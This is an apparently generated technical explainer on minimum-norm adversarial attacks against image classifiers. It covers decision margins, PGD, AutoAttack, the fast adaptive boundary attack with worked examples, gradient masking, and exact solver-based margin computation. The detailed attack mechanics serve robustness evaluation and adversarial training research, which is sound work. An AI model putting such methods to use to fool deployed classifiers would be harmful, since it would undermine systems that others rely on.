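# Minimal-perturbation attacks, decision margins, and whether better margin estimates improve adversarial training

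## What a decision margin is and how adversarial training relates to it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. For example, an image classifier may recognise a panda but label it a bucket after pixel changes that can be too faint for a person to notice. The decision margin of a classifier at an input is the size of the smallest change that causes such an error. Inputs with large margins are hard to attack, so one way to make a classifier robust is to measure its margins during training and enlarge them. Measuring margins accurately takes a lot of computation, while approximating them takes less. The question is whether more accurate margin estimates produce a more robust classifier.

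A neural-network classifier turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. A norm measures the size of a change to the input as a single number. Three norms are common. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the values, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one value.

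Robustness in one norm need not carry over to another, because the usual limits in each norm allow different changes. CIFAR-10, the standard test set, consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, each with 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1. The usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, or about 0.031, which lets every value shift by up to eight of its 255 brightness steps. A change that uses the full limit on every value has an ℓ2 size of about 1.74 and an ℓ1 size of about 96, while the usual limits in those norms are 0.5 and 12. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences under several norms, and the model that came first under ℓ∞ ranked in the bottom half under each of the others.

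### Decision margin and logit margin

Take an input x, and write φ(x) for the score of its true class minus the highest score of any other class. The classifier is right when φ(x) is positive. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, pose the search for the smallest harmful change as a constrained minimisation, which in this notation reads:

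d(x) = min ‖δ‖ subject to φ(x + δ) ≤ 0 and x + δ a valid input.

Here δ is the change, or perturbation, and an image is valid if all its values lie between 0 and 1. We call d(x) the decision margin. Boundary points are inputs where the true class ties with another class, so φ is zero, and the nearest one determines d(x). For neural networks the minimisation is non-convex and NP-hard, so most work relies on attacks that return a small perturbation without proof that it is the smallest.

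The quantity φ(x) is called the logit margin, which is easy to confuse with the decision margin. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) explicitly distinguishes the logit margin, which is a gap between outputs, from the decision margin, which is a distance between inputs.

A linear classifier with two inputs and two classes illustrates the difference. The true class has the score 2x₁ + 3x₂, and the other class has the score 2 − x₁ − x₂. At the point (1, 1) the scores are 5 and 0, so the logit margin is 5. At any input, the gap between the scores is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2. Its gradient, the rates at which it changes with each input, is (3, 4). For a linear classifier with no limits on the input, the distance to the boundary in a given norm is the gap divided by the dual norm of this gradient. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and ℓ1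 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other.

| Norm for the distance | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Distance to the boundary | A nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 5 | 5/5 = 1 | (0.4, 0.2) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 | (0.29, 0.29) |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 5/4 = 1.25 | (1, −0.25) |

The ℓ1 point has a negative coordinate. If inputs must lie between 0 and 1, the second input can fall only to 0, so the first must change to make up the rest, and the margin rises to about 1.33.

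Multiplying both scores by ten makes them 50 and 0, so the logit margin grows from 5 to 50. The gradient becomes (30, 40), so every numerator and denominator in the table grows tenfold and the distances stay the same. The classifier makes the same decisions everywhere and is just as easy to fool. A large logit margin therefore doesn't prove that the decision margin is large, although in some trained networks the two rise and fall together across inputs. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) calls this property margin consistency. It reports that in weakly consistent models, the correlation between the two margins varies so much between classes that the logit margin is a problematic proxy for the decision margin.

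For a real network, the same division gives a first-order estimate of the decision margin. It uses the gap and its gradient at x, and treats the network as linear from there to the boundary. The estimate takes little compute, but it is inaccurate to the extent that the gradient changes along the way.

### Two questions an attack can ask

An attacker can look for a perturbation within a fixed size ε, called the perturbation budget, that makes the model misclassify a given input. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. The size of the smallest possible successful perturbation is the input's decision margin, so the size of any successful perturbation the attack finds is an upper bound on the margin.

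Knowing the minimal distance for each input is more informative than knowing only whether an attack succeeds at a given budget. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under any perturbation up to that size. Scionis and colleagues write this as the share of inputs whose minimal distance exceeds ε. Suppose a model misclassifies one of five images without any attack, which counts as a distance of zero, and has margins of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05 on the other four. Its accuracy without an attack is 80%. Its robust accuracy is 60% at ε = 0.015, 40% at 8/255, and zero at 0.05. The same five distances give the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. If the distances come from an attack and some are too large, the curve is too high and the model looks more robust than it is.

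Using the full curve can change how models compare. When Scionis and colleagues recomputed rankings over a range of ℓ2 budgets on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places. Most published results still give robust accuracy at a single budget, and most of them use two tools, PGD and AutoAttack.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual fixed-budget attack. It starts at or near the original input and repeatedly takes a step in the direction that raises the model's loss, moving the point back into the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true class, so it is high when that probability is low.

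AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) assembled in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Two of them are versions of PGD with automatic step sizes. APGD-CE uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a different loss and targets specific wrong classes. The third, the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), is a minimum-norm attack that projects onto a linear approximation of the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and lowered the reported robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust models, bases its rankings on AutoAttack.

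Such corrections are often necessary because of gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail even though small successful perturbations exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists several causes, including operations without a correct gradient and deliberate randomness. Large differences between the model's scores can also be enough to cause masking. In the linear example, the cross-entropy gradient is the negative gradient of the gap multiplied by the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. That probability is about 0.0067 for scores of 5 and 0, and about 2 × 10⁻²² for scores of 50 and 0. At still larger scales, a computer rounds the whole gradient to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

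Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network. Its robust accuracy under PGD was 90.2% at 8/255. They then divided all its scores by a million, which changes none of its decisions, and the same attack reduced robust accuracy to 12.9%, or to 2.5% with a larger step size. FAB reduced it to 0.3% on the original network, and they prove that FAB's result does not depend on the scale of the scores.

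AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a randomised defence on 100 CIFAR-10 test images. Its robust accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack but only about 11% under attacks adapted to the defence. Robust accuracy measured by attack is always an upper bound, because a stronger attack might lower it, so a claim that one training method beats another is only as reliable as the attacks used to test it.

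### What adversarial training does to margins

Adversarial training means attacking the current model during training and teaching it to classify the perturbed inputs correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

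Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L for the loss and y for the true class. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and the training algorithm then updates θ on the perturbed inputs as it would on ordinary data. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack in their tests. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench for the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% and a best result of 75.28%. Robustness comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images, where the 98 models average 87.49%, about 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

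The min-max formula applies the same ε to every input, regardless of its decision margin. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) showed that adversarial training maximises a lower bound on an input's margin if ε is smaller than that margin, but an upper bound if ε is larger. Raising an upper bound does not necessarily increase the margin. Ding and colleagues concluded that ε for each input should equal its current margin, which is a strong reason to estimate margins during training.

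Measurements are consistent with this indirect and uneven effect. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used DeepFool, a fast minimum-norm attack, to track average margins on three image datasets. Under ordinary training, the average margin rose sharply in the first epoch and then declined, even as test accuracy improved. Adversarial training considerably reduced this decline. DeepFool's distances are only moderately tight upper bounds on the true margins, so the trend is more reliable than the values.

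Averages can hide losses at individual inputs, so Xu and colleagues examined images one by one. They took two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one with no robustness and one with a robust accuracy of 42%, and ran a single step of adversarial training on a batch of images. For each correctly classified image, they calculated whether the decision boundary was moving towards it or away from it. The boundary was moving towards 28.8% of the images with margins below 8/255 in one network and 29.4% in the other. One batch per network is a small sample, and the boundary's speed at one moment does not determine the margins after thousands of steps, but the result shows that a fixed-budget update can shrink the margins of some of the most vulnerable inputs it trains on.

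### What "a better margin estimate" can mean

Training that acts directly on margins needs an estimate of them, and that estimate can improve in several ways. The estimated distance can come closer to the true d(x). The boundary point that the search finds can lie closer to the true nearest boundary point. The margin gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the margin changes as the model's parameters change, can also become more accurate. Each training step uses this gradient to update the parameters.

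An attack can estimate the margin accurately without finding the nearest boundary point. Suppose an input is at 0 on a line, with boundary points at −1.00 and +1.02. An attack that finds only the right-hand point gives a margin of 1.02, an error of 2%. But a training step that pushes this point outwards may leave the left-hand point where it was, so the true margin stays the same. With high-dimensional inputs, this can happen in many more directions. Xu and colleagues report that FAB, given enough iterations, reliably finds locally closest boundary points. Their formula for the boundary's movement remains valid at such a point, but it describes the movement only there, and the globally nearest point may be some way off.

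An estimate of the margin can be exact while its gradient is wrong. *Does simple trump complex?* (Brooks, Davel and Mouton, 2025) describes a 2018 training method by Elsayed and colleagues that maximises the first-order estimate. Differentiating the full fraction with respect to the parameters requires second derivatives, which are slow to compute, so the method treats the denominator as a constant. In the linear example, the first-order ℓ2 estimate is 5 divided by 5, which equals the true distance of 1. But if a training step can multiply all scores by a common factor, the true margin stays the same while the numerator grows. Because the method treats the denominator as constant, the calculated gradient favours larger scores even though they add no robustness.

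Errors in the distance can also be harmless. An attack may move in the right direction but stop 10% beyond the boundary. Its reported distance is then 10% too large, but a short search back along the same line finds the correct point.

Existing methods tend to change several of these things at once. Brooks and colleagues contrast Elsayed's approach with Xu and colleagues' Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), which searches for a boundary point iteratively and calculates the margin gradient with a closed-form expression. DyART also uses a different loss and ignores misclassified inputs. If it produces a more robust network, the cause may be the better distance, the better point, the better gradient, or none of them. A clean test would keep the network, data, loss and amount of computation fixed, improve one aspect of the margin estimate, and compare robust accuracy under strong attacks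 at several perturbation budgets.

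## How the fast adaptive boundary attack finds a nearby boundary point

The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) approximates the curved decision boundary with a flat one, moves to the flat boundary, and repeats the approximation from there. The first-order estimate of the margin uses the same approximation, as does DeepFool, an older attack.

### The first-order estimate and DeepFool

Write c for the true class, f_l for the score of class l, and g_l(z) = f_l(z) − f_c(z) for the lead of class l over the true class at a point z. Every such lead is negative where the classifier is right, and the boundary with class l lies where g_l reaches zero. Close to z, the network behaves roughly like its linear approximation, which turns this boundary into a hyperplane, the set of inputs u with

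g_l(z) + ⟨∇g_l(z), u − z⟩ = 0.

The distance from z to the hyperplane in the ℓp norm is again the gap divided by the dual norm of its gradient:

|g_l(z)| / ‖∇g_l(z)‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

With several wrong classes, the first-order estimate is the smallest of the distances estimated for each class at the original input. Each distance is the true class's lead over that class divided by the norm of the lead's gradient. The nearest boundary may not belong to the class with the second-highest score. Suppose the true class leads one wrong class by 2, with a gradient of norm 4, and leads another by 1, with a gradient of norm 1. The estimated distances are 0.5 and 1, so the first class has the nearer boundary despite its lower score.

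The first-order estimate can be smaller or larger than the true distance to the boundary, whereas a successful attack always gives an upper bound. Take a classifier with a single input t and a lead of t − t²/4 − 0.75 for the wrong class. At t = 0 the lead is −0.75 and its slope is 1, so the estimate is 0.75. The slope falls as t grows, so the lead doesn't reach zero until t = 1, and the estimate is too small. If the slope grew instead, the estimate would be too large.

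*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turned this calculation into an attack. The attack moves to the nearest hyperplane, recalculates all the hyperplanes at the new point, and repeats until the predicted class changes. Because the steps often converge on the boundary without crossing it, the attack multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 at the end. With two classes, the procedure is a version of Newton's method for finding roots.

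On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, and the ℓ2 norm of its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's. An earlier attack based on penalised optimisation took more than 50 seconds per image and averaged 2.4%. But DeepFool is greedy. Each step takes the shortest route from the current point to the estimated boundary, with no correction to keep the search near the original input. It also stops at the first misclassified point without looking for a closer one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that it may not converge to the smallest perturbation.

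### One iteration of FAB

Croce and Hein designed FAB to keep the search close to the original input, x. The first run starts at x. At each iteration, FAB takes the current point, z, linearises the boundary with every wrong class there, and selects the hyperplane closest to z. It then projects both z and x onto that hyperplane. If the linear approximation were exact, the projection of x would be a nearest point to x on the boundary with the selected class.

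Both projections respect the limits on pixel values. DeepFool ignores these limits when it projects and clips the result afterwards, which can move the point back across the boundary. In the linear example above, where the true class leads by 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, the nearest boundary point to (1, 1) in the ℓ1 norm is (1, −0.25). Clipping gives (1, 0), where the true class still leads by 1. FAB's projection gives (0.67, 0), which is on the boundary at an ℓ1 distance of 1.33. For an input with d values, the exact projection takes about as long as sorting d numbers, much less than a pass through a large network. If no valid input lies on the hyperplane, FAB moves to the corner of the valid region nearest the hyperplane.

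Let δ_z be the shift from z to its projection and δ_x the shift from x to its projection. The next point is a weighted mix of the two, clipped to the valid range:

z_new = clip[(1 − α)(z + ηδ_z) + α(x + ηδ_x)].

The weight α controls the pull towards the original input:

α = min{‖δ_z‖ / (‖δ_z‖ + ‖δ_x‖), α_max}.

FAB calculates the hyperplane at z, so the hyperplane is most reliable near z. When z is close to the hyperplane, α is small and the search stays near z. α grows as that distance increases, up to a cap, α_max. Croce and Hein set the cap at 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and at 0.05 on Restricted ImageNet, a version of the ImageNet photo collection with fewer, broader classes.

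The factor η makes each step overshoot the hyperplane so that the attack crosses the true boundary sooner. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, η is 1.05, which makes both shifts 5% longer than the projection requires. On Restricted ImageNet, η is 1.3. FAB has no other step size to tune, because the distances to the hyperplane determine how far it moves.

### Closing in after a success

When an iteration lands on a misclassified point, FAB saves the point if it is the closest so far. It then moves a tenth of the way back towards the original input:

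z ← (1 − β)x + βz, with β = 0.9.

The next iteration starts from this new point, which is usually near the boundary and closer to the original input x than before. DeepFool would have stopped by now, but FAB keeps crossing the boundary and stepping back, so over many iterations it moves along the boundary towards x.

The saved point usually lies slightly beyond the boundary because of the overshoot and the errors in the linear approximation. After the last iteration, FAB therefore searches the straight segment between the saved point a and the original input x. Let G be the lead of the class that the model predicts at a, so G(a) is positive and G(x) is negative. If G changed linearly along the segment, it would be zero at

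a − G(a)(a − x) / (G(a) − G(x)).

Croce and Hein's published formula mistakenly has a plus sign instead of a minus sign between the two leads in the denominator. If G(a) = 1 and G(x) = −3, the correct denominator is 4, and the point moves a quarter of the way from a to x. With the plus sign, the denominator is −2, and the point moves away from x by half the distance between a and x.

Since G isn't linear, FAB applies the formula three times. Each time, the new point replaces one end of the segment, either a if the model misclassifies the point or x if the model classifies it correctly. This takes only three forward passes through the network.

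Croce's implementations for AutoAttack and the AdverTorch library (*fast_adaptive_boundary.py*) both omit this search, so the distances they find can be slightly larger than necessary. The AdverTorch code also calculates α for the first image in a batch and applies it to the whole batch. The cap on α limits the effect, but an image's result can still depend on which image comes first.

The steps so far are deterministic, so a second run from x would find the same point. FAB therefore starts each further run from a random point at a set distance from x. This distance is half the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far, or half a preset radius ε if that is smaller. FAB returns the misclassified point closest to x from all the runs.

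### A curved boundary in two dimensions

A classifier with two inputs and a curved boundary shows why the starting point matters. Let g(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂² − 1 be the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, so the model misclassifies an input when g is positive. The original input is (0, 0), distances are in the ℓ2 norm, η is 1, and no pixel limits apply.

The boundary is x₁ = 1 − x₂², so a boundary point's squared distance from the origin is (1 − x₂²)² + x₂², or 1 − x₂² + x₂⁴. This is smallest at x₂² = 0.5, where it equals 0.75. The nearest boundary points are therefore (0.5, ±0.707), and the true decision margin is √0.75 ≈ 0.866.

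At the origin, g is −1 and its gradient is (1, 0). The linearised boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 1, and both projections land on (1, 0), which is on the true boundary. The first-order estimate and the first run of FAB therefore both give a distance of 1, about 15% too large. Neither more iterations nor overshooting helps, because the gradient at every point on the horizontal axis points along that axis, so the search never leaves it.

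The attack then restarts at (0.4, 0.3), which is 0.5 from the origin, or half the best distance so far. There g is −0.51 and its gradient is (1, 0.6), so the linearised boundary is x₁ + 0.6x₂ = 1.09. The current point projects to (0.775, 0.525), 0.437 away, and the origin projects to about (0.801, 0.481), 0.935 away. The formula for α gives 0.437 / (0.437 + 0.935), or about 0.32, which the cap reduces to 0.1. Mixing the two projections gives about (0.778, 0.521). There g is about 0.049, so the model misclassifies this point, which is 0.936 from the origin.

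Repeated backward steps and new projections reduce the distance further:

| Search | Point reached | Distance from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| First run, from the original input | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Restart, iteration 1 | (0.778, 0.521) | 0.936 |
| Restart, iteration 2 | (0.737, 0.515) | 0.899 |
| Restart, iteration 3 | (0.722, 0.532) | 0.897 |
| Restart, iteration 4 | (0.707, 0.546) | 0.893 |
| True nearest point | (0.5, 0.707) | 0.866 |

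With more iterations, the distance levels off at about 0.87. The improvement comes from starting at a point off the axis. The pull towards the original input contributes almost nothing to the first of these steps, which would reach a distance of 0.9361 instead of 0.9358 with α = 0.

The final search would also help if FAB stopped after the first iteration of the restart. On the segment from (0.778, 0.521) back to the origin, the formula first gives a point at distance 0.892, just on the correctly classified side of the boundary. Its second estimate, 0.901, matches the true crossing to three decimal places. This distance is still larger than 0.866 because the search only covers one line.

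Each successful point lies on or beyond the boundary, so its distance from the original input can't be below 0.866. The distance to the closest point found is an upper bound on the margin. Extra runs can lower this bound but can't show that it has reached the true margin.

Exact symmetry of this kind is unlikely in a trained network, where different starting points can lead to separate parts of the boundary. The benefit of extra runs varies a lot between networks. In Croce and Hein's tests, one run of FAB was almost enough for a CIFAR-10 network trained adversarially in the ℓ∞ norm, whose robust accuracy at 8/255 was 23.8% after one run and 23.3% after 100. An MNIST network with the same kind of training, attacked in the ℓ2 norm with a budget of 1.5, fell from 47.0% after one run to 20.6% after ten and 12.2% after 100, so a single run would have greatly overstated its robustness.

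### What the additions to DeepFool contribute

Croce and Hein tested FAB's additions separately on the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, using ℓ∞ attacks. Mixing in the projection of the original input improved on DeepFool even without the backward step. With the backward step and the same number of runs, a cap of α_max = 0.1 gave lower robust accuracy than α_max = 0, which removes the pull towards x. Random restarts lowered it further. At a budget of 0.35, the network's robust accuracy was 89.8% under DeepFool, 48.7% under one run of FAB, and 23.8% under 100 runs.

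These results cover one network and one norm, so the size of each contribution may differ elsewhere. The whole attack's advantage over DeepFool is much better established. Croce and Hein measured average perturbations on three MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks, and FAB's were smaller than DeepFool's on all six in both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. On the CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool's average distances were 30% to 37% larger than FAB's. The gap was largest on the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network under ℓ2 attacks, where DeepFool averaged 4.95 and FAB 1.12.

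A training method that relied on DeepFool would therefore often overestimate margins by a third, and the error would vary with the network. FAB's distances are also upper bounds, so DeepFool's true error may be larger.

### Rescaled scores and masked gradients

Rescaling the scores doesn't change FAB's result, because it multiplies g_l and its gradient by the same number. The hyperplane, the projections, α and the final search therefore stay the same. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the result either, because FAB uses only differences between scores.

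PGD with the cross-entropy loss lacks this property, which is why one CIFAR-10 defence has 90.2% robust accuracy under that attack but 0.3% under FAB. The network's designers did not train it adversarially, and they had reported only 31.4% robust accuracy themselves, using PGD with a different loss.

FAB also did well on a network whose gradients make other attacks less effective, even though its scores had not been rescaled. For the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network at an ℓ2 budget of 2, robust accuracy was 57.8% under PGD and 0.2% under FAB, each with 100 restarts. It was 64.4% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, a slower minimum-norm method that minimises a mix of perturbation size and score gap. Croce and Hein attribute FAB's success to its using only the gradient's direction, not its size, to place the hyperplane.

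FAB can also step in the wrong direction. When Croce and Hein tested published defences with AutoAttack, FAB left one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy at 79.28%, the same as without an attack, while the gradient-free Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. On another network, FAB left accuracy at 58.13%, although AutoAttack's four attacks together reduced it to 0.26%. Scale invariance removes one cause of gradient masking, but an attack that linearises the network still needs gradients that point towards the boundary.

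Croce and Hein consider FAB unsuitable for testing randomised defences. It returns points on or very near the boundary, so a small random change in the network can restore the correct label.

### Published comparisons

Croce and Hein compared FAB with PGD and several specialised attacks on three networks per dataset: one trained normally, one trained adversarially in the ℓ∞ norm, and one trained adversarially in the ℓ2 norm. They measured robust accuracy at five perturbation budgets for each network and norm. FAB and PGD each had 100 restarts on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Restricted ImageNet, each had five restarts for ℓ1 attacks and ten for the others. PGD ran 1.5 times as many iterations as FAB so that both nominally made the same number of passes through the network. PGD's step size had been tuned on some of the same networks.

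The specialised attacks included the linear region attack, which relies on many networks being exactly linear within small regions; the elastic-net attack for the ℓ1 norm; and SparseFool, a variant of DeepFool that changes few pixels. The table gives the average robust accuracy over all networks and budgets, with lower values meaning a stronger attack.

| Datasets | Norm | FAB | PGD | Best other attack |
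|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 45.47% | 46.07% | 58.81% (DeepFool) |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 35.57% | 44.94% | 36.97% (linear region) |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 | 29.46% | 49.51% | 35.79% (elastic-net) |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 27.83% | 26.91% | 35.61% (DeepFool) |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ2 | 33.24% | 31.75% | 45.69% (DeepFool) |
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ1 | 38.12% | 40.64% | 71.31% (SparseFool) |

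FAB has the best average in four of the six rows, but much of its lead in the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms comes from the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network. Without that network, FAB's lead shrinks from 6.3 percentage points to 0.5 over the elastic-net attack, and from 1.4 to 0.7 over the linear region attack. It still beats PGD by 3.4 points in the ℓ2 norm and 11.8 in the ℓ1 norm. The remaining lead over other minimum-norm attacks is small, but each of those attacks works in only one norm, while FAB uses the same settings in all three.

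On Restricted ImageNet, PGD produced the lowest robust accuracy, or tied for it, in 13 of 15 ℓ∞ cases and 14 of 15 ℓ2 cases, although FAB was never more than 3.4 points behind. PGD also did better at the larger ℓ∞ budgets on the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network. At 0.325, it reduced robust accuracy to 64.7%, while FAB left it at 81.3%. FAB did better on the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, where it reduced robust accuracy to 23.3% at 8/255, compared with 29.6% for PGD.

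PGD's results here are also partly due to its cross-entropy loss. With a different loss, a fixed-budget attack like PGD can match FAB at a given budget. Croce and Hein later ran targeted PGD with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, and on most CIFAR-10 networks it reduced robust accuracy about half a point more than FAB did.

### Running time and the number of classes

FAB's nominal cost is two forward passes and one backward pass through the network per iteration. With 100 iterations and 100 runs, that comes to about 30,000 passes per image. Croce and Hein report these total times in seconds for 1,000 images:

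| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FAB, 10 restarts | 161 | 1,209 |
| FAB, 100 restarts | 1,613 | 12,093 |
| Carlini–Wagner (ℓ2) | 944 | 3,691 |
| Elastic-net (ℓ1) | 606 | 3,398 |
| PGD, 100 restarts, five budgets (ℓ∞ or ℓ2) | 3,825 | 31,900 |
| PGD, 100 restarts, five budgets (ℓ1) | 14,106 | 70,110 |

PGD's times cover five attacks, one per budget, while FAB covers all the budgets with one. For a single ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget, PGD would take about a fifth of the time in the table. On CIFAR-10 that is roughly 6,400 seconds, about half as long as FAB with 100 restarts. PGD can also save time by skipping images it has already attacked successfully at a smaller budget. FAB with ten restarts is faster than PGD in either case, and its average robust accuracy in the ℓ∞ norm was 46.18%, close to PGD's 46.07%.

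With these run times, FAB is practical for testing a finished network but not for training one. With ten restarts, one pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take about 17 hours on the same hardware, and training needs many passes. A training method that uses FAB has to use far fewer iterations and restarts.

The nominal count also leaves out computation that grows with the number of classes. To find the nearest hyperplane, FAB needs the gradient of every class's score at every iteration. The AdverTorch version calculates these with one backward pass per class, so each iteration takes ten backward passes for a ten-class problem and a thousand for a thousand-class problem. Memory use also grows. A standard ImageNet image has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, so the gradients for 1,000 classes contain about 150 million numbers, or roughly 600 megabytes per image at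 the usual precision. Brooks and colleagues consider the search too computationally demanding to use during training even for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

Croce and Hein's solution is a targeted version of FAB. It chooses one wrong class in advance and linearises only the boundary between that class and the true one, so each iteration needs only one gradient regardless of the number of classes. The first target is the wrong class with the highest score at the original input, and further runs use the next-highest classes. The target only guides the search, so a point that the model assigns to any wrong class counts as a success.

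AutoAttack uses the targeted version with nine target classes. Croce and Hein compared it with five restarts of the untargeted version on 32 CIFAR-10 networks, and the targeted version gave lower robust accuracy on 29 of them. Most differences were below one percentage point. The largest was on the network that Ding and colleagues trained with their margin-based method, MMA, where robust accuracy fell from 47.18% to 42.47%. On MNIST, the targeted version was weaker on eight of nine networks, by 0.5 to 2.3 points. The two versions had different numbers of runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of targeting. A likely benefit of targeting is that each target sends the search to a different part of the boundary, while an untargeted run always follows the hyperplane that looks closest from the current point.

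Unlike the original FAB, the targeted version in Croce's AutoAttack code discards any perturbation larger than the budget ε and stops trying target classes for an image once it has fooled the model within that budget. This saves time when measuring robust accuracy at one budget. But an untried class may have a closer boundary, so the distances from an AutoAttack run can be looser estimates of the margin than FAB would give if it tried every target.

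## How close attacks come to the true distance, and what exactness costs

Like any attack, FAB gives only an upper bound on the decision margin, and measuring how far that bound lies above the true value requires an exact calculation. Solvers can do this calculation for small networks, and in the largest test so far it took about an hour of processor time per image. On large networks, researchers can only compare attacks with each other.

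### Why the exact margin is hard to compute

Many image classifiers consist largely of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU takes a weighted sum of values from the previous layer and outputs that sum if it is positive (the unit is on) or zero otherwise (the unit is off). The network is exactly linear within each region of inputs that turn on the same units. Finding the nearest point on the decision boundary within one region is a linear program for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms and a quadratic program for the ℓ2 norm, and computers solve both quickly.

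The difficulty is the number of regions. A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ possible on-off patterns. Some may never occur, but a single layer of n units can produce all of them if it has at least n inputs, linearly independent weight vectors and no limits on the input values. Such a layer with 50 units has more than 10¹⁵ regions.

A solver doesn't have to check every region, but probably no exact method is fast on every network. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has a successful perturbation within a given budget is NP-complete. Checking a proposed perturbation takes only one pass through the network, but an algorithm that could always decide quickly whether a successful one exists could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly. The result holds for the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and for attacks that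 aim at a particular wrong class.

The proof uses ReLUs to compute logic. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then "not a" is 1 − a, "a or b or c" is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), and "all m conditions hold" is ReLU(s − m + 1), where s is the number of conditions that hold. A network can combine these to compute any formula in 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. If the network changes its prediction exactly when the formula is true, an attack on the network has to solve the formula. A complete proof must also handle inputs that are neither 0 nor 1.

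This is a worst-case result, because Marro and Lombardi chose their networks to fit the formulas, regardless of whether training would produce them. They also proved that finding parameters that make a network robust at even one input is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most theorists believe is strictly harder than NP. This problem is thought to be harder than finding an attack because the parameters must withstand every perturbation within the budget, whereas an attacker needs only one that works.

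### How a solver handles one ReLU

Mixed-integer programming gives each ReLU a variable a that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. Suppose the unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, and call its output y. Four inequalities then describe the ReLU exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a is 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y to equal z. If a is 0, the first and third force y to be zero. A unit whose input cannot change sign within the search area is always on or always off, so it needs no such variable. The solver then minimises the size of the perturbation subject to these constraints, the weighted sums between layers, the limits on pixel values and the condition that a wrong class at least ties with the true one.

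The solver bounds the minimum distance from above and below. The distance to any misclassified input is an upper bound. For a lower bound, the solver lets a take any value between 0 and 1. This makes the problem linear and easy to solve, but it also permits outputs that the real ReLU could not produce, so the minimum it finds is never larger than the true one. The solver then splits the problem into two cases, a = 0 and a = 1, and continues with other units until the two bounds meet.

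A network with one input t and one ReLU illustrates the procedure. The original input is t = 0, and valid inputs lie between 0 and 1. The ReLU receives z = 5t − 2, which ranges from −2 to 3, and outputs y. The wrong class's score exceeds the correct class's by y − 1, so the decision boundary is at y = 1, where t = 0.6. In this example, an attack has already found a misclassified input at t = 0.8.

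| Step | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the attack's result | 0 | 0.8 |
| Allow any a from 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| Try a = 0: y is zero, so no solution exists | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| Try a = 1: y = 5t − 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

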